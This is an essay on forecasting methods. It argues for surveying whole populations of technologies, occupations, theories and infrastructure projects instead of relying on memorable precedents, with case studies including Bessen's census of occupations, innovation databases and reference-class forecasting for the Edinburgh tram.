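# Surveying Whole Populations of Technologies Instead of Citing Memorable Precedents

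## Why list whole populations of technologies instead of citing memorable ones?

People usually argue about a new technology by comparing it to old ones. To predict what artificial intelligence will do to jobs or the balance of power, they keep returning to the same few cases: the atomic bomb, electricity, the steam engine, and the printing press. A *memorable precedent* is a past technology that someone cites because it comes readily to mind, not because a rule selected it. In a survey, researchers instead define a set of cases, list or sample them, and count how often the outcome in question occurred.

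Two precedents, the horse and the bank teller, come up repeatedly in the debate on AI and jobs. American farms had 26,493,000 horses and other equines in 1915 and about 700,000 a century later, a fall of 97%. Annie Lowrey used these figures in *The Atlantic*, in a passage quoted in *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s* (DeLong, 2026). She told workers to ask themselves, "Are you coal, or are you a horse?" Steam engines made coal more valuable but did not do the same for horses. Many people also expected bank tellers to vanish when cash machines arrived, but the job survived.

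Politicians have drawn opposite lessons from the history of bank tellers. In 2011 Barack Obama cited cash machines as an example of businesses getting by with fewer workers (Conversable Economist, 2015). When a *New York Times* columnist asked Vice President J. D. Vance about AI and human obsolescence, Vance replied that America has more tellers today than when the cash machine appeared. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, argues that both men were wrong. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch from 21 to about 13, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more of them, helped by deregulation, and the total number of tellers rose. Then customers got smartphones and stopped visiting branches, and the number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, tells much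 the same history but finds it reassuring, because he thinks today's language models are still in the cash-machine phase. The same case can therefore support alarm or reassurance, depending largely on the year in which the account ends.

### Bessen's census of occupations

James Bessen, a lecturer at Boston University School of Law, did much to spread the teller story with a 2015 book. A year later, his *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) traced what had happened by 2010 to all 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, some because people stopped wanting the service (boardinghouse keepers) and others because a newer technology made the service pointless (telegraph operators). He could attribute only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, largely to automation, meaning that machines took over the work itself. His column for general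 readers, *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job* (Bessen, 2016), rounds the total to 270, so both figures circulate.

The count required some investigation because census categories change. IPUMS, a project that makes census records comparable across decades, had already matched the 1950 occupations to the lists of 1990 and 2010. But the census merges shrinking occupations into larger categories, so a missing name could mean that the occupation had disappeared or only that its label had changed. Bessen therefore checked every 1950 occupation that had been renamed or merged into a broader group. He judged the causes himself, and another researcher might classify a few cases differently.

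Any such count needs a population and a sampling frame. The *population* is all the cases that a claim is about, which for Bessen means roughly every occupation in the American economy between 1950 and 2010. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the cases come, and it may miss part of the population. Bessen's frame is the 1950 census list, so an occupation that arose in 1960 and died in 1990 is not counted. The length of the list is also partly a matter of convenience. Wyatt and Hecker (2006) report in *Occupational Changes*, a study for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, that IPUMS cut the 1950 list to 230 occupations to get a consistent series over time.

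The *inclusion rule* is the stated test for whether a case counts. Bessen's rule admits only occupations that disappeared largely because of automation, which leaves out telegraph operators even though technology made their occupation obsolete. Fox News, relaying a report by Quartz, attributes 32 of the lost occupations to falling demand, five to technological obsolescence and one to automation. If that second-hand breakdown is right, widening the rule from automation to technology raises the count from one to six, and ignoring cause altogether raises it to 38, or 14% of the list.

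A *reference class is* the set of past cases compared with a new case, and the *base rate* is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Someone wondering whether automation will eliminate her occupation can use Bessen's list as the reference class, which gives a base rate of 1 in 271, or about 0.4%, over sixty years. This base rate is a useful check on bold forecasts. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working with machine-learning specialists, judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including those of accountants and loan officers. Bessen points out that three years later, none of the 37 had disappeared.

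The weak point of Bessen's count is its unit of analysis, the occupation. An occupation that loses half its workers counts the same as one that doubles, because both still exist. Automation removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet weaving jobs increased because cheap cloth sold so well. Typesetters lost work to graphic designers with computers. A count of vanished occupations doesn't distinguish these cases. It also leaves out shifts in employment between occupations, such as Wyatt and Hecker's finding that professional, managerial, clerical, sales and most service workers grew from a quarter of American employment in 1910 to three quarters in 2000.

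Workers can also lose out while keeping their occupation. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, matched patents to job tasks and found that exposure to labour-saving technology lowered workers' earnings. Freund and Mann, in a working paper on AI and earnings, observe that automation changes the tasks inside jobs long before it eliminates the jobs. The choice of unit complicates comparisons even within one occupation. Oks reports that the number of full-time tellers halved in twelve years, whereas Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller positions have fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, with more than 340,000 remaining.

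An article in Time reports Bessen's argument that history offers optimistic guidance to people who fear AI will eliminate jobs, and it cites the count of 271 occupations in support. On its own, the count is good evidence that automation seldom abolished a whole occupation between 1950 and 2010, but it is hardly any evidence about how many people lost work. Bessen also allows in the paper that AI might automate jobs completely in the future.

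### What recall does to a sample

Suppose history contains 1,000 technologies and 50 of them were dramatic, meaning they changed society abruptly. Suppose also that people can recall half of the dramatic technologies but only 2% of the other 950. They would remember 25 dramatic cases and 19 ordinary ones, so about 57% of the cases they remember would be dramatic, compared with 5% of all technologies.

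Nobody in this example has made a factual mistake. All 44 cases are real and the description of each may be perfectly accurate. The error arises because a dramatic technology is 25 times as likely as an ordinary one to come to mind, and the odds shift by exactly that factor:

true odds × ratio of recall rates = odds among recalled cases

(50 : 950) × (50% ÷ 2%) = 25 : 19

Someone who knew both recall rates could calculate the true share of 5%, but in practice no one knows them. Recalling twice as many technologies of each kind wouldn't help either. People would then recall all 50 dramatic technologies and 4% of the rest, 88 in total, and the dramatic share would still be 57%.

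*Selection on the outcome* means choosing cases because of the result under study, and it can happen without any intent to mislead. The horse is a famous example because the horse population collapsed. Fortune (2026) listed word processors, spreadsheets and online shopping alongside the cash machine, all cases in which the jobs survived, though it conceded that the cash-machine parable "cuts both ways". An equally accurate list that began with typesetters, telephone operators and horses could support the opposite conclusion.

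Complete lists and random samples are better ways to gather cases. A complete list, such as Bessen's, includes everything in the frame, so any remaining error comes from the frame and the rules. A random sample gives every case in the frame a known chance of selection. Its results will be off by chance, but we can calculate the likely size of the error, which shrinks as the sample grows. In the invented example, 44 technologies drawn at random would include about two dramatic ones on average, and five or fewer about 98 times in 100. A convenience collection consists of whatever cases were at hand, such as those in a well-known book or those that readers sent in. Even a large, carefully checked one can be wrong by any amount, because no one knows how the cases got there. Many collections of past technologies, including some very useful ones, are convenience collections.

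Single cases are still useful. One case is enough to prove that something can happen, and therefore to refute a claim that it never does. The tellers are a counterexample to the idea that a machine which takes over most of an occupation's tasks must shrink the occupation, and the horses are a counterexample to the idea that demand for a kind of labour always recovers. A single case can also show how something came about, often far better than a count can. For example, a table of 271 occupations doesn't show that cheaper branches led to more branches, and so to more tellers.

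A single case can't show that something happens "usually" or "rarely". Schickling writes that "isolated task automation rarely results in large-scale job losses", and Oks thinks it quite rare for a technology to replace the human while the surrounding way of working stays the same. Both may be right, but these are claims about frequency, and a history of bank branches is only one observation. Bessen's paper provides some of the missing evidence. Comparing occupations since 1980, he found that at the average level of computer use, employment in an occupation grew about 1.7% a year faster, or 0.45% once he allowed for the jobs that computer users took from other occupations in the same industry. He warns that the association may not be causal. Still, the comparison gives him a reason, beyond the tellers' own story, to call them representative.

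### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman traced this way of thinking to an embarrassing experience of his own, which he recounts in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft textbook would take, and their guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox, whose own guess had been in line with the rest, realised that about 40% of those teams had never finished, and he couldn't think of any that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. They carried on anyway, but the book took eight years and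 the ministry never used it.

Fox had all the relevant information before Kahneman asked, but he had not used it in his forecast. Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the two ways of thinking the *inside view* and the *outside view*. The inside view uses the details of the case at hand, such as the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. The outside view starts from the record of similar cases, and the forecaster can then adjust for whatever is special about the new one. According to the forum LessWrong, people have since stretched the term "outside view" beyond this meaning. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used the idea to explain how organisations go wrong. Decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, so their forecasts are too optimistic.

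The best-known argument for consulting statistics is itself an anecdote, as Kahneman acknowledged. He called the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and said it should not count as evidence for the method. Fox's figures also covered only the teams he remembered. If he forgot teams that folded early, the true failure rate was higher than 40%. Later researchers replaced such recollections with databases of finished projects and tested whether forecasts improved.

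The curriculum team could easily choose a reference class because other curriculum teams existed. In a 2023 interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, Kahneman said the choice is harder for a new film, which could be compared with the director's earlier films or with others in its genre. He advised using several classes and thinking again if they disagree. The choice is even harder for AI, because people compare it to anything from a software tool to a new species.

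### Claims about AI that depend on counts

Four kinds of claim about AI need a survey of a whole population of technologies, because each is about how often or how fast something happens. One is about whether progress in a technology tends to follow its trend or jump years ahead of it. The atomic bomb is a poor guide here, since people cite it in large part because it was sudden, and the research group AI Impacts looked for other cases. The natural unit to survey for this question is a trend in some measure of performance, such as speed or explosive power.

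Claims about adoption speed need a different unit, one technology in one country, because the same invention can reach two countries decades apart. Claims about leads, such as the fear that whichever firm or state gets ahead in AI will stay ahead, need a record of how long past leaders kept their position, including the many leaders now forgotten.

Harm may be the hardest thing to count. People who warn about AI can cite technologies that did terrible damage, and people who dismiss the warnings can cite panics that look silly in retrospect. A base rate has to include both, as well as the fears that faded and left little record. To find those, a researcher needs a list made before the outcome was known.

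## What counts as a technology, and where do the lists come from?

Before counting technologies, a researcher has to decide what one technology is. This choice of *unit of analysis* affects both the number of cases and the share that look like successes. Artificial light, for example, can be one case or many thousands.

A historian who counts functions, the jobs people want done, would count artificial light as one technology, while an engineer who counts devices might count several. The arc lamp, which passes a current through the air between two carbon rods, lit streets from the 1870s. Filament bulbs followed around 1880 and fluorescent tubes in the late 1930s. The LED started in the 1960s as a dim red indicator and is now the usual choice for a new lamp.

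Grouping patents gives yet another count of technologies. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts American patents into *domains*, groups of inventions that achieve the same function using the same scientific principles. Lighting takes up several domains, including candles (124 patents), lamps in hand tools (129) and lighting systems and fixtures (21,777). The paper estimates that performance improves by 2.8% a year for candles, 3.3% for lamps in hand tools and 16.6% for lighting systems and fixtures.

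| Unit | Cases | Test of success | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 1 | People still use it | 1 of 1 |
| Device | 4 | Firms sold it widely | 4 of 4 |
| Device | 4 | It is the usual choice for a new lamp today | 1 of 4 |
| Patent domain | 3 | Performance improves by over 10% a year | 1 of 3 |
| Patent | 22,030 | It belongs to a domain that improves that fast | 99% |

The average improvement rate also depends on whether domains or patents are counted. The mean across the three domains is 7.6% a year, but the mean across their patents is 16.4%, because almost all the patents belong to the fast domain. Performance doubles in about nine and a half years at the first rate and in about four and a half at the second.

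A researcher can also track one measure of performance, such as light produced per watt, across all devices instead of listing the devices themselves. This choice greatly affects claims about sudden jumps. The LED appears abruptly in the 1960s on a list of devices, but its efficiency started far below the filament bulb's and took decades to overtake it, so its invention caused no jump in efficiency. One technology can also have several trends, such as light per watt, light per dollar and lamp life. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes a collection of performance data with 71 measures for 28 technologies.

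The right unit for counting technologies depends on the claim being made. A list of functions can't show how often new devices fail, because people have wanted light, transport and medicine throughout history and will go on wanting them.

### Lists that people compile

The oldest way to build a sampling frame is to read histories of technology and write down the important cases. Economists who study long booms and slumps have made several lists of *basic innovations*, radical new products or processes that can open up whole industries. Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen merged two of these lists, one by Haustein and Neuwirth and one by van Duijn. De Groot and Franses (2005) report in *Cycles in basic innovations* that the merged list covers 1764 to 1976 and has at most eight innovations in any year. The trend they fitted to it implies a total of roughly 240.

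An innovation enters such a list because a historian later judged it important, so failures are almost never included. De Groot and Franses also acknowledge that the compilers' personal biases affect the lists, that the label "basic" is sometimes arbitrary, and that the counts are unreliable near the end of the period. Their fitted trend rises about ninefold over the two centuries. Some of that rise is presumably real growth in innovation, but compilers may also know more about their own century.

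Asking specialists spreads the judgement over more people. The Science Policy Research Unit (SPRU) at the University of Sussex asked several hundred experts to name significant innovations in their industries, and built a database of about 4,400 that firms introduced in Britain between 1945 and 1983. It covers many more ordinary products than a historian's list does, but experts can only name what they remember, so an industry whose experts forget more innovations will look less inventive than it was. SPRU also required a successful commercial introduction, so its database leaves out failures too.

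Trade journals are less exposed to hindsight. Sjöö, Taalbi and colleagues built SWINNO, a database of Swedish innovations, by recording the significant innovations reported in trade journals and technical magazines. They found more than 4,000 for 1970 to 2007. Lund University's *Swedish innovations SWINNO* now extends coverage to 2022 and adds a historical collection that starts in 1889.

Finland has a similar database, SFINNO, with about 3,400 innovations from 1985 to 2009. *The prevalence of publicly stimulated innovations* reports about 4,100 Swedish and 2,600 Finnish innovations from 1970 to 2013. Its Finnish total is lower than SFINNO's despite the longer period, presumably because it includes only the most significant innovations.

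Trade-journal editors report on new products before they know whether the products will sell, so lists drawn from these journals can include products that failed after launch. That makes the lists a much better source than the other two for estimating how often innovations succeed once they reach the market. They still miss ideas that firms abandoned before launch, improvements that factories kept to themselves, and anything editors didn't find interesting enough to print.

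The lists also differ widely in what they count as an innovation. The Swedish list averages about 93 a year for one small country, while the historians' merged list averages about one a year for all countries combined, so a base rate from one list can't replace one from the other.

### Lists extracted from patents and other texts

Singh and colleagues divided 5,083,263 patents, nearly all those in the American system, into 1,757 domains with at least 100 patents each, rather than choosing cases by hand. Nobody has measured the performance of that many technologies over time, so they started from 30 whose improvement rates were known. Among these, the rate was related to how central a domain's patents were in the network of citations between patents. They used this relationship to estimate the rate for every other domain.

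According to MIT News, which reported the published version, the estimates run from 2% a year for a domain covering hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for one covering systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, so computing is not a typical technology. But almost all of these rates are extrapolations. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* describes an earlier model of the same general kind, which explained 76% of the variation in improvement rates among the 28 technologies used to fit it. It could well be less accurate for technologies that nobody has measured.

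An inventor can patent something that never sells, so patents cover many individual failures. But the 100-patent minimum excludes whole technologies that inventors gave up on early. Patents also omit trade secrets and anything else inventors chose not to patent.

Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, used the words inside patents to find technologies. They took about three million patents by American inventors, with application years from 1976 to 2014, and extracted every two-word phrase that appeared at least twice in the same patent. This gave them 17 million phrases, which they cut down in four steps:

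1. They removed phrases that already appeared in a large sample of American English from before 1970, leaving 1.5 million.
2. They kept phrases from heavily cited patents, leaving 36,563.
3. They kept phrases that matched a Wikipedia page laid out like a page about a technology, leaving 4,277. This excluded phrases such as "greenhouse gases" and "performance metrics".
4. They kept phrases whose patenting took off after 1976, which meant reaching 100 patents, weighted by citations, and then growing at least 10% a year for five years. This left 1,899 phrases, which they grouped into 1,286 technologies.

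They then used earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors, to rank the technologies but not to choose which ones to include. Of the technologies on the list, 276 came up in more than 100 calls, and these account for about 77% of the job advertisements that mention any listed technology. An earlier version of the project, *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021), reported on just 29 technologies. Much the same team, working with the same kinds of text, therefore arrived at 29, 276 or 1,286 cases, depending on the inclusion rule.

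AI also appears on this list more than once, with separate entries for machine learning and the self-driving car. The take-off rule dates machine learning to 1994, long before most people had heard of it.

The third step relies on a fairly rough filter. When research assistants classified a sample of the Wikipedia pages by hand, their confident judgements agreed with it 73% of the time. The bigger problem for a base rate is that steps two and four admit only technologies that took off, so the success rate among the 1,286 is automatically 100%. Some of them are obscure, such as the ultrasonic horn, but none is a technology that inventors tried and dropped. Kalyani and colleagues wanted to know how jobs spread out from the places where new technologies began, and a list of successes is fine for that, but it can't show how likely a promising technology is to spread. CHAT, a dataset of technology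 use by country, has the same limitation, because governments rarely collect statistics on technologies that nobody adopted.

### Do basic innovations come in clusters?

In 1975 the economist Gerhard Mensch argued that basic innovations cluster in depressions. He thought firms have little reason to gamble on radical innovations while their existing products make money, so they do it only when profits collapse. Researchers have debated his claim ever since, and much of the debate has been about lists of innovations.

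According to Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, Clark, Freeman and Soete objected early on that Mensch had taken his data somewhat arbitrarily from a 1958 book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman. That book was not meant to be a representative sample, and it was more about inventions (when someone first made a thing work) than innovations (when someone first put it on the market). Kleinknecht later combined several lists and counted an innovation more than once if it appeared in more than one of them.

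To see why this matters, it helps to know what no clustering would look like. If innovations arrive independently at an average rate of μ a year, the chance of getting exactly j of them in a given year follows the Poisson distribution:

Pr(j) = e^(−μ) × μ^j ÷ j!

If innovations occurred purely by chance, at an average of 1.5 a year, about 22 years in a century would have none and six or seven would have four or more. A historian could easily see droughts and waves in such a record. The usual check is to compare the variance of the yearly counts with their mean. In a Poisson process the two are equal, and a variance above the mean, called *overdispersion*, is a sign of clustering.

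Counting innovations twice can by itself produce overdispersion. Suppose innovations arrive at random, and half appear in one source while the other half appear in two. A researcher who counts every appearance will get a variance about 1.67 times the mean, and may report clusters that come entirely from combining the lists.

Silverberg and Verspagen counted each innovation once, used the earliest date where their sources disagreed, and allowed for the upward trend in innovation. They still found some overdispersion, but the clusters didn't recur at regular intervals, and one burst of innovation didn't seem to set off another. They concluded in *Breaking the waves* that the evidence supports only the weakest version of the clustering hypothesis.

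De Groot and Franses used the same merged list and reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. They had tried 66 different cycle lengths and kept the ones that fitted best, which makes it much easier to find a cycle by luck. Even so, the 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant in the final model. They also found that innovation peaked at the economy's low points between 1883 and 1970, as Mensch had predicted, but that in the century before 1850 innovation was low at those points too. Kleinknecht and van der Panne (2006), in *Who was right?*, re-examined several of the lists and favoured clustering.

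These lists show at most that basic innovations arrive somewhat unevenly, and they can't be used to predict when the next burst is due. They contain only about one innovation a year, so changing a few dates or entries can alter the pattern, and none of the compilers drew their cases at random.

### A random draw of scientific theories

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument, and one of them did draw a random sample. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject, such as the idea that heat is a fluid called caloric. He suggested that for every successful past theory we still accept, one could find half a dozen that we don't. If so, today's successful theories are probably wrong too.

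Moti Mizrahi objected that a list of hand-picked failures can't support a claim about how often theories fail. In 2013 he gathered the theories that had entries in several Oxford reference works on science and its history, and drew 40 of them at random. Scientists still accepted 29, had abandoned six and were debating the other five. At Laudan's ratio, about 34 would have been abandoned. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, since finding six abandoned theories in a sample of 40 implies a rate of roughly 7% to 29% among all the theories he gathered.

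The sampling frame is easier to attack. Editors write reference works for today's readers, so they have more reason to include a theory scientists still use than a forgotten one. Leaving aside the debated cases, Mizrahi found a ratio of 6 abandoned theories to 29 accepted ones. If the books covered 90% of accepted theories but only 10% of abandoned ones, the true ratio would be nine times as high, or 54 to 29, and about 65% of theories would have been abandoned. Nobody knows the real coverage rates, and drawing 4,000 theories from the same books wouldn't reveal them.

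The sample also doesn't quite match Laudan's claim, which was about successful theories, because a theory can get a dictionary entry without having predicted much. Many of the accepted theories may also be recent and so have had little time to fail. The unit of analysis is a problem here too, as it is with lamps. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in a substance called the ether. Physicists have since dropped the ether but kept much of the mathematics, so whether the wave theory of light survived depends on whether it counts as one theory or two.

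## Does forecasting from a database of past cases work?

Railways are easier to count than scientific theories. Each has an approved budget and a final cost, so researchers can list finished railways and see how far each budget was from the final cost. *Reference-class forecasting* uses such a list to correct the cost estimate for the next railway, which turns Kahneman's outside view into a routine that a planning office can follow.

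Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, did much of the work of developing the method. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out the version he designed with the consultancy Cowi for Britain's Department for Transport. A planner works through it like this:

1. Choose a class of finished projects similar to the new one. The class has to be large enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
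2. Calculate each project's overrun, which is its final cost divided by its estimated cost, minus one, with inflation removed. Then put the overruns in order, from lowest to highest.
3. Place the new project in that distribution. Planners should treat it as a typical member unless they have hard evidence that they estimate better or worse than their predecessors did.
4. Decide what chance of staying within budget is acceptable and add the matching *uplift*. For an 80% chance, the uplift is the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within.

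budget = estimate × (1 + uplift)

The department's class for roads had 172 projects, and 80% of them overran by 32% or less. A road estimated at £100 million therefore needs a budget of £132 million for an 80% chance of staying within it, or £115 million for a 50% chance.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
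| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

Planners traditionally add a fixed contingency instead, often 10%, according to *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, a document on the British government's website. A 10% contingency would have been enough for only 40% of the roads.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first official use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for Line 2 of a new Edinburgh tram for the Scottish Parliament. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts, drawn from a class of 46 projects. A 50% chance of staying within budget required £357 million (255 × 1.40), and an 80% chance required £400 million (255 × 1.57). Arup thought even these figures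 were probably too low, because the department had designed the uplifts for projects that were ready for approval and Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018), written as evidence for the public inquiry, describes what the planners did next. In 2005 they argued that the tram belonged with standard civil engineering projects, but the study they relied on had only three projects in that category, all of them roads. They also cut their uplift from 44% to 24% on the grounds that they were managing the risks well, and claimed to be more than 95% sure of staying within the available funds, whereas the rail class implied a chance of about 80%.

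By the final business case of December 2007, the planners had dropped the uplift and relied instead on a risk register, a list of things that might go wrong with a guessed probability and cost for each. A computer simulation based on the register suggested that an extra 15% of construction cost would be enough with 90% certainty. In the rail class, the same certainty required an extra 68%.

The tram's cost overran by 52% in real terms. If Flyvbjerg and Budzier measured this from the approved budget, as Flyvbjerg did for the projects in the class, then a 57% uplift would have covered the overrun, but a 40% uplift would not. At least a fifth of the rail projects in the class had larger overruns.

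That result supports using the rail class rather than the risk register, but it only loosely tests Arup's forecast because the city folded Line 2 into a larger scheme, and the trams that began running in 2014 served a shortened route. A single project also can't show whether an "80% chance" was right. Checking that would require collecting many such forecasts and seeing whether about four in five of the budgets held.

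### What is in Flyvbjerg's database

Flyvbjerg's first collection, published in 2002, had 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects from 20 countries that cost $349 million on average. Of these, 86% cost more than planned, and the average overrun was 28%. The collection grew to 806 projects in 2012 and 2,062 in 2016, according to *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018). In the popular book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner count more than 16,000 projects in over 20 fields, including dams, nuclear plants, Olympic Games and IT.

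The database includes a project if the researchers can find cost data they consider valid and reliable. They couldn't sample projects at random because no complete list of projects exists.

Some projects overrun by far more than the average. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that 6% of 63 light-rail projects had overruns of 143% or more. IT overruns are even more skewed. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report an average of 73%, but only 18% of projects overran by more than 50%, and those averaged 447%. Those projects contribute about 80 percentage points (18% of 447), more than the whole average, so the rest must have come in slightly under budget as a group.

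*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) finds that IT overruns follow a *power law*, which has this form for large overruns:

Pr(overrun > x) ∝ x^(−α)

If α were 2, for example, overruns above 400% would be a quarter as common as overruns above 200%, and overruns above 800% would be a quarter as common as those above 400%. Managers often assume a bell-shaped normal distribution, in which large values become rare much faster, and those who do will badly underestimate the risk of a disaster.

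A small class may also miss rare disasters. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that 20 to 30 projects are usually enough to start with. But if 6% of projects are extreme, a random class of 20 has a 29% chance of containing none of them, and a class of 30 has a 16% chance. An uplift set to cover 80% of cases also doesn't show how bad the worst fifth can be.

For investors with many projects, Flyvbjerg recommends the uplift that leaves a 50% chance of an overrun, since savings on some projects can pay for overruns on others. This uplift is too low when a few very large overruns pull the average well above the median, because the total cost of a large portfolio depends on the average. For example, an investor who estimates a total of £1 billion for a hundred similar bridges and adds 23% has £1.23 billion to spend, but at the average overrun of 33.8% the bridges will cost about £1.34 billion.

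### The dispute over the sample

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), the construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this work in unusually strong language. They argued that the 258 projects were not a representative sample and that Flyvbjerg had relied too heavily on data from other people's studies. They also objected to measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build, preferring the budget at the signing of the contract.

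The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on which estimate it is measured against. Suppose a council approves a tram at £100 million, signs contracts for £130 million two years later, and ends up paying £143 million. The overrun is 43% against the estimate at approval and 10% against the contract price.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that both baselines are legitimate because they suit different questions. The contract price is the right baseline for judging contractors, but they wanted to know whether politicians had accurate figures when approving a project. This defence of the measure seems right to me, but it means the claim that "nine out of ten projects overrun" doesn't show how well builders performed.

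Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they had already conceded in the original 2002 paper that the sample might not be representative. They argue that the bias makes overruns look smaller than they are, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones have reasons to hide the figures. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the bias, and auditors and scholars may also be drawn to notorious projects, which would make overruns look larger. They also treat statistical significance as proof that the sample was big enough, but a significance test can't detect bias in how projects were selected. Outsiders can't easily check the data, since many sources supplied them under non-disclosure agreements.

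The share of projects with overruns varies widely between collections. An earlier study by Love found overruns in 95% of 58 Australian transport projects, even when measured from the contract. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found them in 65% of 51 projects that it researched by hand, but in only 34% of 542 projects from a consultancy's database. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject the 34% figure because Grattan had removed 56 projects with very high overruns and had assumed that a project was on budget if it found no public evidence otherwise. Average overruns were positive in both Grattan collections, so costs do seem to be underestimated on average, but the share of projects that overrun depends heavily on which projects are included and which baseline is used.

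The two sides also disagree about causes. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and deliberate understatement by planners who want funding, while his critics emphasize complexity and changes to a project's scope. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui continued the argument in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (2019). A forecaster can use the distribution without resolving this disagreement, provided that future planners err in the same way as past ones. Compulsory uplifts might change how they err. Planners competing for money could lower their estimates to make room for the uplift, and Flyvbjerg himself warns that contractors may spend a reserve just because it is there.

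### Tests of accuracy

To show that forecasting from a database is better than the old method, researchers have to compare the two on the same cases. A long record of overruns shows only that the old forecasts were bad.

In *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare reference-class forecasting with other methods. These included Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs through a project many times with varying costs and durations, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work completed and money spent so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

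Results like this depend on how the forecaster decides which projects are similar. In *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) asked 76 project managers what makes projects comparable and derived six properties from their answers. They then tested the method on 52 real projects using cross-validation, forecasting projects they had left out when building the class. This guards against choosing a class because it fits the known results. A planning office has no such safeguard. In Edinburgh, for example, planners moved a tram into a class of three roads.

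Psychologists have tested a looser version of the idea on political forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of tournaments, sponsored by American intelligence agencies, in which volunteers gave probabilities for world events. Some volunteers received less than an hour of training a year in comparison classes and several other techniques, and a control group received none. The researchers used the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Trained forecasters scored 6% to 11% better than the control group.

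It is hard to know how much of that gain came from comparison classes. Chang and colleagues say future work should isolate which parts of the training helped. *Better forecasting*, a set of online course notes, reports that another group in the same project learned to build scenarios by exploring assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases. This approach is closer to the inside view, and it also improved accuracy by around 10%.

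Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested forecasting by analogy in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute, and asked them to choose the outcome from a list. Experts using their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing. Other experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was, and matched its outcome to one of the options. An administrator then derived a forecast from their answers. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, and 60% of the time when the expert had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

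Those experts may have known more, so we can't credit the whole 60% to having a second analogy. The analogies also came from memory, so they were subject to its distortions. Still, the experiment is encouraging for anyone who has no database, because listing and rating cases did better than unaided judgement even without a proper sample. It covered only eight conflicts, so it can't show how far the gain would carry over to other subjects.

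### Do managers who think their project is unique do worse?

People often resist these methods by saying that their case is different. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg called this *uniqueness bias*, the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as more unusual than they are.

*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) distinguishes local uniqueness from global uniqueness. A city's first tram is locally unique but not globally unique, because other cities have built dozens. It also cites research on IT projects in which managers who saw their project as unique performed significantly worse than others. In a sample of 219 projects, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and two colleagues found that the more unique a project seemed to its managers, the worse it tended to perform (*Uniqueness Bias*, 2024).

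This association has at least three possible explanations. The belief may do harm, as Flyvbjerg thinks, by stopping managers from learning. Or the managers may be partly right, since a project with unfamiliar technology is both more unusual and more likely to overrun. Managers of a failing project may also come to describe it as unique because that excuses the failure. Testing these explanations against each other would require an independent measure of how unusual each project was, and ideally ratings collected before the work began.

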